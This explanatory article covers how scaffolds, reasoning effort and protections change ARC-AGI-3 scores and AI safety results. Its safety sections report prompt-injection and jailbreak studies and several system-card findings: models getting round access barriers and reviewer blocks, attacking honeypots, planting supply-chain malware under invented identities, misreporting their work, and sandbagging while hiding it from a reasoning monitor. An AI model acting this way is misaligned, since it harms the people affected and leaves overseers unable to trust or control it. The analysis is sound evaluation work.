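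In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol at max effort on the public games. Sol scored 13.3% with the official scaffold. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and used about a sixth as many output tokens. According to OpenAI, Sol reasoned more briefly before each move because it could rely on what it had already worked out. The company reports only the combined effect, so we don't know how much each setting contributed.

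### GPT-6 Astra with and without the two features

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in two scaffolds. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own context-management features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
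|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra's worst score with the Provider Adapter is 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter also made each run 34% to 60% cheaper.

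How much extra reasoning helps depends on the scaffold. Going from medium to max effort adds 24 points in the Standard harness but almost nothing in the Provider Adapter, where Astra is already near the maximum score. One game is worth about 1.8 points, so the Provider Adapter scores differ by at most two games. ARC Prize ran each configuration only once, so the 99.9% at high effort is not good evidence that high is better than max.

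Astra scored lower at low effort than with no reasoning, possibly because the Standard harness discards private reasoning but carries the visible reply forward. A model may do more of its thinking in the reply when reasoning is turned off, and do that thinking privately at low effort. With the Provider Adapter, "none" has the lowest score, which fits this explanation. ARC Prize doesn't explain the result, and chance may also have played a part.

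Customers can't set reasoning effort to "none" for Astra or, according to OpenAI's current documentation, for GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. At low effort, which customers can choose, Astra scored 17.5% in one scaffold and 98.0% in the other.

With the Provider Adapter at max effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, but it was expensive. The 99.9% run cost about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and another $5 for each one they completed. Each of the 12 Astra runs cost more than $10,000, the most ARC Prize's testing policy allows for a single run.

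### Which scores are comparable?

OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra in its own scaffold and changed two settings "to better match real-world performance". The Sol score comes from the Standard harness, so anyone comparing the two scores directly would attribute the scaffold's effect to the new model. The Next Web later acknowledged that its launch coverage had made the same comparison without this caveat.

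| Comparison | Same games? | Same scaffold? |
|---|---|---|
| Astra 99.9%, Sol 7.8% | Yes | No |
| Astra 62.7%, Sol 7.8% | Yes | Yes |
| Astra 99.9%, Sol 38.3% | No | Nearly |
| Sol 38.3%, Opus 5 30.2% | No | No |

The like-for-like comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, assuming ARC Prize did not improve its scaffold between the two tests. Astra's lead is then 54.9 points instead of 92.1, which is still a very large improvement. Comparing the models with production features would require Sol's score on the semi-private games with retained reasoning and compaction, which neither organisation has published.

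The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* comes from the last row of the table. But it compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the semi-private ones. In the official scaffold, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, so the public games were probably easier for it. If the two settings had raised its semi-private score in the same proportion as its public score, Sol would have reached about 22%, below Opus 5.

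ARC Prize's statements about the two sets conflict. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper, from April, calls the public set "materially easier", while the current testing policy describes it as harder than the semi-private set. Sol's results fit the paper's description better.

Even the official scores for Sol and Opus 5 may not be fully comparable. The Decoder reports a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Claude's API already offered. If it did, some of Opus 5's lead came from the difference between the APIs.

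### A shared scaffold or the product's own features?

ARC Prize wants to measure how a model handles games that nobody has prepared it for. It mainly worries that a scaffold may contain human knowledge about the games. To test this, it hired researchers to build scaffolds for three public games, then tried the scaffolds on the whole public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special scaffold and 97.1% with one called the Duke harness. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize also wants every company's model to have the same prompt and information, so that differences in score come from the models.

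The Duke result is a good reason to exclude scaffolds built for the benchmark, but a weak reason to exclude retained reasoning and compaction, which contain no information about the games. Astra's score also rose on semi-private games, so the improvement wasn't limited to games that scaffold designers could study.

From one move to the next, a model in the Standard harness keeps only what it wrote down. ARC Prize compares the official test to a person walking into its testing centre without preparation, but that person would remember what they were thinking one move earlier.

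ARC Prize believes that an AGI (an AI system that can learn any skill a person can, and just as efficiently) should be able to manage with its own notes. Astra took good notes, using a compact notation it invented for the positions of objects, the rules and its planned moves, but it scored far lower with them than with its reasoning retained. The Standard harness therefore partly tests how well a model decides what to write down. This is a real ability, but people who use Astra in Codex depend on it less.

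François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted part of OpenAI's case in July. According to The Decoder, he ruled out scaffolds made for the benchmark but said general API settings available to all users were fair. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" if companies use different settings, but considered this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported. ARC Prize has since said it will report results from both scaffolds.

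OpenAI argues that its models learn in training to work with their earlier reasoning, and that its products let them do so. An evaluation that discards the reasoning therefore tests a configuration that differs from both training and the products. This argument is strong if the score is meant to show what Codex users can expect. It is weaker if the score is meant to compare companies, because a higher score could then come from better context management rather than a better model. Coding scaffolds raise the same problem.

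OpenAI looked into the settings because Sol's score seemed too low. It would have had less reason to investigate a setting that made the score too high, so companies' own corrections are likely to raise scores more often than they lower them. But here, ARC Prize's tests of Astra independently confirm that the settings have a large effect.

### Claude Opus 5 with other scaffolds

Other companies have reported even larger gains for Claude Opus 5. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, which promotes an open-source toolkit for building agents, compares that score with the model's official 30.16%. It also reports that Nvidia's AVO scaffold reached 100% with the same model.

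The Strands scaffold saves the current grid in one file and the game's history in another. Opus 5 can search these files, write and run programs, and check the results before it writes a list of actions to a third file. The scaffold carries out the actions, records what happened and calls the model again. Opus 5 wrote 734 scripts over 25 games.

Code execution is especially useful under ARC-AGI-3's scoring, because running a program doesn't count as an action. A model can write a simulation of the game and search it for a short solution before making a move. ARC Prize saw Astra do something similar in PRO-LONG, another scaffold with code execution. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols. ARC Prize describes such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since its human testers couldn't run code.

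The 99.95% and 30.16% scores are hard to compare because Strands tested 25 games, the size of the public set, while the official score is for the semi-private set. ARC Prize does not accept public scores as evidence of progress, and it has released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. However, outside researchers have little choice but to use the public games. *Schema* (2026), which introduces another scaffold for these games, also uses only the public set because ARC Prize doesn't release the others for general academic use.

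Strands says developers use this same minimal scaffold in their products. But its test code follows PRO-LONG, whose developers had worked with ARC Prize on testing the benchmark, so at least part of the setup comes from work on these games. Strands has published its code, so others can check the result.

The Strands and Nvidia results make it plausible that Opus 5 can solve nearly all the public games if it can run code and keep files. Coding agents such as Claude Code let it do both, so the official score probably understates what Opus 5 could do in them. To find out by how much, an evaluator would have to run Opus 5 on the semi-private games in Claude Code, without instructions written for the benchmark.

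### Who gets the extra features?

OpenAI says it uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex, but API customers may not get them. According to OpenAI's documentation, GPT-5.6 models use reasoning from earlier turns by default, but earlier models do not. Even with GPT-5.6, the customer's program has to link each request to the previous response or send back the full history, including the encrypted reasoning. A program that sends back only the visible messages runs the model in a setup much closer to the Standard harness. Switching to a different model family during a conversation also loses the earlier reasoning.

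The features make no difference to someone who asks a single short question, because there is no earlier reasoning to retain or long history to summarise. They should matter more to someone whose agent works for hours, though the ARC-AGI-3 results don't measure the benefit outside puzzle games. The Claude Code bug described above, which discarded the model's earlier reasoning, suggests that losing this reasoning can hurt ordinary programming work too. The bug also shows that a product can temporarily lose a feature that an evaluator would expect it to have.

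A high score with these features doesn't guarantee that a product works well on long tasks. ARC Prize has confirmed a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). TecStudio doesn't name the scaffold, but the Provider Adapter seems more likely, because GPT-6 Astra scored much lower in the Standard harness.

Some users complained that GPT-6.2 Astra repeated steps and stopped during long tasks to ask strange questions. It also scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index. Tibo, an OpenAI employee, said early testers' assessments differed from the public's reaction partly because some of them had used the model before OpenAI made changes in the final days before launch.

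## Do safety results hold at other effort levels and with other protections?

Settings can affect a model's safety as well as its capabilities. Safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, resists malicious instructions, describes its work honestly and stays within the limits of its task. Developers often run these tests at maximum effort or with the product's protections off, but many people use the models at medium effort with several protections on. A safety score at one effort level is only a rough guide to the score at another, and for recent commercial models, protections seem to affect safety more than effort does.

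### Why more reasoning could help or hurt

A model that reasons before it answers can compare a request with its rules and work out where each part of its input came from. Knowing the source matters for *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. If a user asks for a summary of a page, an instruction inside the page to forward the user's files has no authority because it didn't come from the user. A model that reasons for longer has more chance to notice this.

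Longer reasoning also gives the model more chances to go wrong, just as pass@k rises with more attempts. If each step independently has a 0.1% chance of containing something harmful, the chance of at least one harmful step is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000.

A harmful step matters more if the model can't undo it. A model can reject a bad idea in its private reasoning and still give a safe answer, but it can't recall an email it has already sent. Higher effort often means more turns and more tool calls, which give the model more chances to do something it can't undo. It may also make the model more persistent, so that it looks for a way around a restriction instead of reporting that it is stuck.

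### Experiments with early reasoning models

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how much two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned under attack. In one test, the model had to answer a question using a web page that also contained planted instructions to output a particular word. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most configurations. Attacks on arithmetic problems followed the same pattern, except when the attacker's goal itself required a calculation. In that case, a little extra reasoning at first made the attack more successful, probably because the model could now carry out the attacker's instruction.

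The results on refusals were mixed. More reasoning helped against a fixed set of 35 known *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It also seemed to help against human attackers. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced, until they had 20 successful prompts for each level. The researchers then tried each level's successful prompts on the other four.

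| Measure | Lowest level | Second | Third | Fourth | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The averages are imprecise because each level has only 20 successes. If the attempts were independent, the difference between the lowest and highest levels would be about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The differences among the middle three levels are not meaningful.

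More reasoning gave little protection against a program that could rewrite a harmful request up to 25 times. The program succeeded within a few attempts at every level of reasoning effort, often by removing any sign of harmful intent. Zaremba and colleagues argue that many of the resulting answers broke no rule, so the grader was stricter than the model's own policy. If they are right, this test is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps a model follow its rules.

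Later in 2025, Wu, Xiang and colleagues partly confirmed and partly disputed these findings in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*. They tested 12 open models and controlled the length of reasoning by cutting it off at a limit or adding the word "Wait" if the model stopped early. Raising the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of planted instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to about 75%. Refusals of plainly harmful requests hardly changed. Such requests are probably easy to recognise without much reasoning, unlike disguised ones.

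Wu and colleagues had told the models in the prompt not to follow instructions in the data, and they attribute most of the improvement against planted instructions to the models having more time to apply that rule. A programmer who leaves such a rule out of the prompt may gain less from higher effort.

They also found that the effect reverses if the attacker can read the reasoning. For one model, the share of tests in which the reasoning stayed free of the planted instruction fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. This often doesn't matter for prompt injection, where the attacker wants to change the final answer. It matters much more if the system prompt contains a password, because the model may repeat it while reasoning. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hide the full reasoning, but open models and some commercial APIs reveal it.

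Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can act before it has finished reasoning. In a further test, the researchers told models they could call tools from within their reasoning. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 tokens to 8,000, the share of tests in which one model avoided unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87%. The tools were simulated and the models weren't trained to use them this way, so this is weak evidence about commercial agents. But it fits the idea that longer reasoning is riskier when the steps are irreversible.

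*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), a third set of experiments, suggests that extra reasoning helps most when a model already resists attacks fairly well, and that training on examples of attacks increases the benefit. A safety result for one model may therefore not apply to another at the same effort level. It also may not apply to the same model at other effort levels, since none of these experiments used the levels that companies now sell.

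### Results for 2026 models

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a browser agent, a model that operates a web browser, with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on and no safeguards, 31.5% of individual attacks succeeded, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. Adding safeguards reduced the rate to 0.5%, and turning reasoning off as well reduced it to zero across all 129 test environments. The drop from 0.5% to zero is too small to show that reasoning made the model less safe.

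OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports many of Astra's failure rates at maximum effort. In one test, the model meets a barrier, such as an access-denied error, that it should respect. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. At medium effort, such attempts might be less common if persistence causes them, or more common if the model needs time to recognise that the barrier is intentional.

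Astra's advantage over Sol can also depend on effort. OpenAI found that Astra's improvement was particularly large at very low reasoning settings on conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged for factual errors. A comparison at maximum effort would understate how much people who use quick replies gain from the newer model.

The same test can have several published results. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target, known as a *honeypot*, outside the permitted area. In the system card, Sol attacked the honeypot in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and in 59.6% on a slightly updated version of the test. OpenAI's launch table lists 48.2%. Astra's rate is zero in all three results.

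OpenAI's launch scores are the maximum at any effort level. On a test where lower is better, "maximum" could mean either the highest failure rate or the best result. If it means the highest failure rate, the launch figure should be at least the 55.4% found at maximum effort, unless OpenAI changed the test or how it counted attacks.

The definition of a failure can matter more than the effort level. In the launch table, Sol's rate of circumventing restrictions is 0.29%. This appears to match a system card test involving Auto-review, a second model in Codex that checks certain commands and can block them. After a block, Sol exploited a gap in the reviewer's setup in 0.3% of runs, but it tried to get around the decision in 5%, mostly by retrying similar commands. OpenAI's instructions forbid such retries, so the 5% figure seems more useful for judging whether Sol obeys its reviewer.

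### Does the model behave differently because it recognises a test?

Higher effort also makes good behaviour harder to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined Astra's reasoning for signs that the model knew it was being tested. Apollo found them in 41.1% of samples at xhigh effort and 50.6% at max, according to OpenAI. The rate may have risen partly because longer reasoning has more room for such remarks. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in its brief tests was not substantial evidence in either direction.

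OpenAI tried to get closer to ordinary use by replaying 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks. For each task, it kept the earlier conversation, used the real Codex scaffold and system prompt, and had the model produce the next turn while another model simulated the tools. A monitoring system flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without permission, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).

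Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6% of these runs, far less often than in Apollo's tests. When OpenAI excluded runs in which either model's reasoning contained such mentions, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This comparison is better evidence of how the models behave for Codex users than the honeypot test is, although OpenAI's employees may use Codex differently than customers do.

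### How small failure rates add up

Even a failure rate of 0.063% per task can matter to a company that runs thousands of tasks. If each task carried the same independent risk, the chance of at least one serious flag in 1,000 tasks would be about 47% with Astra and 74% with Sol. These figures are only illustrative, because a flag may be wrong and some kinds of work are much riskier than others.

For prompt injection, the number of attempts depends on the attacker. The table compares published rates with those the pass@k formula predicts when a successful attack counts as a "success". The figures for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 come from *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026), and those for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder. The Opus 4.6 figures come from an earlier VentureBeat article and are for a model controlling a graphical interface with extended reasoning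 and no safeguards. The tests differ, so the rows don't show how much the models have improved.

| Model | One attempt | Several attempts | Formula's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63.0% within 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |

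The formula is fairly accurate for 10 or 15 attempts but greatly overestimates the attacker's chances for 100 or more, probably because situations differ in difficulty, as coding tasks do. Against Opus 5, an attacker with 15 attempts is still about ten times as likely to succeed as one with a single attempt. The single-attempt rate is a reasonable guide for someone whose agent rarely reads text from strangers. Someone whose agent handles a public inbox needs the higher, multi-attempt rate, because an attacker can easily send many emails.

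The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5's browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If each scenario was one independent attack, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with that result. The test also covered Anthropic's own software, so the result may not hold for a browser agent that another company builds with Opus 5.

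Results from Gray Swan, the security firm behind several of these tests, are hard to compare between companies' reports. Schneier gives a 20.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI gives 27.0% for the same model and number of attempts. The set of attacks or the model's settings may have differed. Astra's 8.5% in OpenAI's report therefore can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%, though a gap that large would probably remain if both models were tested with the same attacks and comparable settings.

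### What the protections change

OpenAI published two comparisons of its models with and without a protection. The first uses its computer-use safety benchmark, for which OpenAI chose tasks that would provoke mistakes. In the second, agents use workplace applications such as email and sales software. Their instructions are ambiguous, and every task can be finished safely. The protection in the second comparison is a *confirmation policy*, a set of instructions about when to ask the user for approval.

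| Test | Protection | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Closest kind of user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | None | 22.0% | 2.4% | A programmer who builds an agent through the API without a reviewer |
| Computer use | Auto-review | 4.3% | 1.8% | Someone using Codex or ChatGPT Work with Auto-review on |
| Workplace applications | None | 18.8% | 3.4% | A programmer who doesn't give the agent a confirmation policy |
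| Workplace applications | Confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | Someone using OpenAI's agents with default instructions |

Auto-review prevents about 80% of Sol's failures on the computer-use benchmark and a quarter of Astra's. Sol fails about nine times as often as Astra without auto-review, and about 2.4 times as often when both use it. The scores without auto-review are the right ones for comparing the models themselves, but they exaggerate how much safety a Codex user gains by switching to Astra, which is much less than an API customer without a reviewer gains.

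The confirmation policy's effect also varies by type of mistake. With the policy, Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions falls from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate of leaking data hardly changes, at 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. A customer mainly worried about confidential files can't assume the policy will help much.

Safeguards can also become much less effective under repeated attack. In the Opus 4.6 test in the previous table, they lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts only from 78.6% to 57.1%. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment without safeguards, so the type of product can matter more than the safeguards.

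A system prompt may be enough to change refusal results. In its system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt than through the API without a system prompt. API results may understate how well the app refuses, but they are the right results for a company that builds its own chatbot and writes no such instructions.

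Refusals can vary far more with who the user is. OpenAI gives verified security specialists a less restricted configuration called Daybreak Blue, so that they can check whether a flaw is dangerous. In the standard configuration, Astra completes 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit, compared with 92% in Daybreak Blue. "Astra refuses to write exploits" is therefore a fair description only of the standard product.

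Some protections work less well at lower effort. Astra writes much less reasoning at medium effort than Sol does. In OpenAI's tests, a monitor that read only the reasoning missed more at medium effort, partly because Astra more often wrote almost none. Monitors that also read Astra's actions performed considerably better, and OpenAI's production system reads both. A customer whose monitor relies on the API's summaries of the reasoning has less information. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated hacking tasks.

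### The UK's supply-chain test

AISI also tested whether Astra would attack systems outside its assignment, including through a *supply-chain attack*, which puts malicious code into software that other people install. AISI gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other models simulated every website and tool, so no real systems were at risk. Astra sometimes won trust for its malicious code by inventing identities and first making honest contributions to a project.

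Astra attacked outside targets far less often when the task instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. According to OpenAI, it did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) with that wording, compared with 60 of 499 (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access. Astra never attacked the honeypot, so a perfect result on one test of staying within scope doesn't guarantee the same on another. Operators can reduce such attacks, though not eliminate them, by stating the limits of a task.

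The test may overstate the danger in real use. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in other settings. AISI was still studying this, and noted that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before they overstepped.

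AISI's scenario is closer to a developer's own hacking evaluations than to ordinary use. Such evaluations can be dangerous too, as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models showed. Based on later testing, OpenAI says the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented that attack. This is the company's own judgement, but customers plausibly had a safer configuration than OpenAI's evaluators did.

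### Settings without a published result

OpenAI doesn't give AISI's supply-chain results both with and without production safeguards, so the published figures don't show how much the safeguards would reduce the attacks. OpenAI's reported results on honesty in coding also come only from tests without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent deception. In these tests, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra at maximum effort. Codex includes those instructions, so the difference between the models could be smaller for its users, as it is with Auto-review.

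Neither of OpenAI's comparisons reports results for Auto-review, the confirmation policy and live monitoring together, the combination closest to what a Codex user gets. The computer-use benchmark includes three Claude models, with failure rates from 9.5% to 18.3%, but only without added protections, so it doesn't show whether Codex or Claude Code is safer as a complete product. The system card also gives no separate alignment results for Astra Pro.

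API customers have the least protection, and how much they have depends on the interface they use. OpenAI does not apply its misalignment monitoring to Astra in the older Chat Completions API. In the newer Responses API, it monitors all requests, but it can't automatically pause a conversation if the customer's program sends each request separately without a lasting connection or stored reasoning. For a programmer who runs a computer-use agent this way at medium effort, the closest published failure rate is Astra's 2.4%, but OpenAI doesn't say what effort level it used to measure that rate.

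## Are dangerous-capability tests run at strong enough settings?

A *dangerous-capability test* measures whether a model could help someone cause serious harm, such as breaking into computers or making a biological weapon. Weak settings are the bigger worry in these tests because they make the model look safer than it is, whereas the worry with most benchmarks is that strong settings make a model look better than the product.

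In cybersecurity, common limits on turns and tokens have hidden a large part of what recent models can do. There is less evidence about biology, where refusals may be a bigger obstacle to measuring ability.

### What a strong test involves

A model gets no credit for a question it refuses, even if it knows the answer. Evaluators can address this by testing a version trained not to refuse or by adjusting the score. For tests of laboratory skills that could matter for biological weapons, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports both the measured score and one that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

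| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Measured score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Finding errors in lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |

The adjustment changes the conclusion only for the third test. That test has 60 multiple-choice questions, so Astra apparently got 38 right and 6 wrong, and refused or deliberately avoided fully answering 16. It needed 10 more right answers to reach the threshold. Random guessing on the 16 would give about four, but Astra got 86% of the other 44 right, so it would probably have passed if it had fully answered all 16 and they were no harder than the rest.

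Counting refusals as correct can also overstate ability, because a model that refuses more gets a higher adjusted score. OpenAI attributes some large score increases over earlier models mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

A model could also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to sandbag a test of dangerous knowledge, the accuracy of both fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to hide the sandbagging from a monitor that read their reasoning, the monitor still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but under 11% of Astra's.

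OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably detect covert sandbagging. Astra was following instructions when it held back, so the result is not evidence that it does so on its own. But if a model did hold back on its own, a better scaffold or a larger budget might not correct its score.

As in ordinary coding tests, the best scaffold depends on the model. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. For each flaw, the model receives the official fix and has 300 turns to build an attack. The benchmark tracks 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to *arbitrary code execution* (running any code the attacker chooses).

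In one version of the test, the scaffold sent messages urging the model to keep working, submit what it had or focus on an achievable goal. With these messages, GPT-5.5 reached the middle tier on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on 8 instead of 16, and about three times as many of its runs ended early because of API failures. An evaluator who used only one of the two scaffolds would have underestimated one of the models.

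The model still mattered much more than the scaffold. Anthropic's Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 18 flaws with the plain scaffold. Of the eight models then available to the public, only GPT-5.5 achieved it, on one flaw, when it ran in Codex.

### How much can a model gain after training?

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed published results on tools, prompting, scaffolds, choosing among several answers and generating training data. To compare these techniques on a common scale, they estimated how much extra training computation would have produced the same gain as each one.

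Most of the techniques helped more than a fivefold increase in training computation would, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase would. Any fine-tuning they required typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. These figures are estimated from other researchers' results, and the models they cover are long out of date.

AISI has since measured how one setting, the token budget, affects performance on hacking tasks. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests AISI ran with the security company Irregular on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and used compaction.

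Earlier models often got stuck or lost track of their work, so a larger token budget rarely helped them much. In the new tests, success rates kept rising with the budget, especially for newer models. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

AISI's later post *More compute, more capability* expresses the effect as a time horizon, the length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time.

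| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The best current models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

AISI had found that the best models' time horizon at the lower budget doubled every 4.7 months. Going from 2 hours to 14 takes about 2.8 doublings, or 13 months at that rate. So a test limited to 2.5 million tokens would understate the best models' capabilities by roughly a year of progress.

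A low token budget also makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, probably because a low limit stops newer models before they can finish the longer tasks they have begun to solve. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task a person could finish in a minute, and millions for one that would take a person an hour. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours.

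AISI used the low limit because, without it, the models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate their time horizons. The limit makes the results comparable across models, but results obtained under it are not estimates of the most that a model can do.

### Is 50 million tokens enough?

Even the higher budget may be too low. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, examined results for ten models on 71 of AISI's hacking tasks, with five attempts per task. They measured how fast each score was still rising at the limit as

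growth = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

This gives the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in budget would add if the score kept rising at the same rate. All ten models were above the cut-off of one point, but that is easy to achieve. With 355 attempts per model, two extra successes in the last doubling of the budget are enough. The result shows that scores had not levelled off, but not that they were still rising quickly.

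Larger budgets help much less on some other benchmarks. The same researchers tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with budgets well above usual. The average gain was about 12 points on both Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, but only 0.3 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, a medical benchmark. METR likewise saw almost no change when it raised the budget for its Claude Code runs.

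AISI thinks extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work. A hacking agent can try an exploit and see whether it works, but a model answering a question about a lab procedure usually can't run the experiment. Huge compute budgets may therefore matter less for written biology tests than for hacking tests, though HealthBench is only indirect evidence for this.

### Could attackers go beyond the test's settings?

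OpenAI says it tried various elicitation methods on Astra, including scaffolds and prompts "where relevant". It calls the results a lower bound, because more fine-tuning, longer runs or a different scaffold could bring out more ability. The statement doesn't specify effort levels or token budgets, so it gives little idea of how far above that bound the true ability might be.

OpenAI removed the six-hour limit on ExploitGym, a larger set of hacking tasks, but kept the 300-turn limit on its own test of recent browser flaws. It says the six-hour limit made little difference. The 300-turn limit may have held back Astra as well as Sol, although Astra used far fewer tokens.

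An attacker could match AISI's budget for little money. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. If each attempt costs $10 and one in 20 succeeds, the expected cost per success is $200.

Evaluators have to pay for many tasks and repeated runs. Mythos Preview's runs on ExploitBench cost $204 on average, or about $25,000 for three runs on all 41 flaws. An attacker interested in one of those flaws could make dozens of attempts for much less.

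Lee and Brumley doubted that a larger budget would help most models on ExploitBench, because many failed runs ended before using all 300 turns. This argument assumes that a model stops because it can't get any further. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026) challenge that assumption in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*. They ran two open-weight models on the same benchmark and let the models continue after declaring themselves finished or the task impossible.

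Both models made further progress when they could not stop by themselves. On about half of the tasks, the stronger result was roughly twice what the same model achieved when it could stop. The gains shrank as runs went on, and one of the models gained less on harder tasks. A model stopping with turns left is therefore weak evidence that it has reached its limit.

Strong test settings matter most for open-weight models. The developer can't withdraw the weights if someone later finds a better scaffold, so the original safety test has to allow for improvements nobody has made yet. A company that offers a model only through its own service can add safeguards later, though perhaps not before someone has misused the model.

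One way to allow for later improvements is to extrapolate. AISI found that each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of points to the success rate. If s is the measured score at budget B and g is the gain per doubling, then the score at a larger budget B′ is roughly

s + g × log₂(B′/B)

AISI gives the example of a model that might score 5% with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points each time the token budget doubles. If that rate continued, the model would score roughly 46% with 400 million tokens. A developer worried about attackers who could use that many tokens would compare 46%, not 30%, with its danger threshold. The trend can't continue indefinitely, since scores can't exceed 100% and may level off much earlier. The estimate also leaves out better scaffolds, which could raise scores at every token budget.

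Developers can also act before the evidence is conclusive. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It tightened its internal controls then, and did not conclude that Astra met the threshold until 1 September. This approach still needs a reasonably strong test, because a very weak one might never raise the suspicion.

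### One score for two purposes

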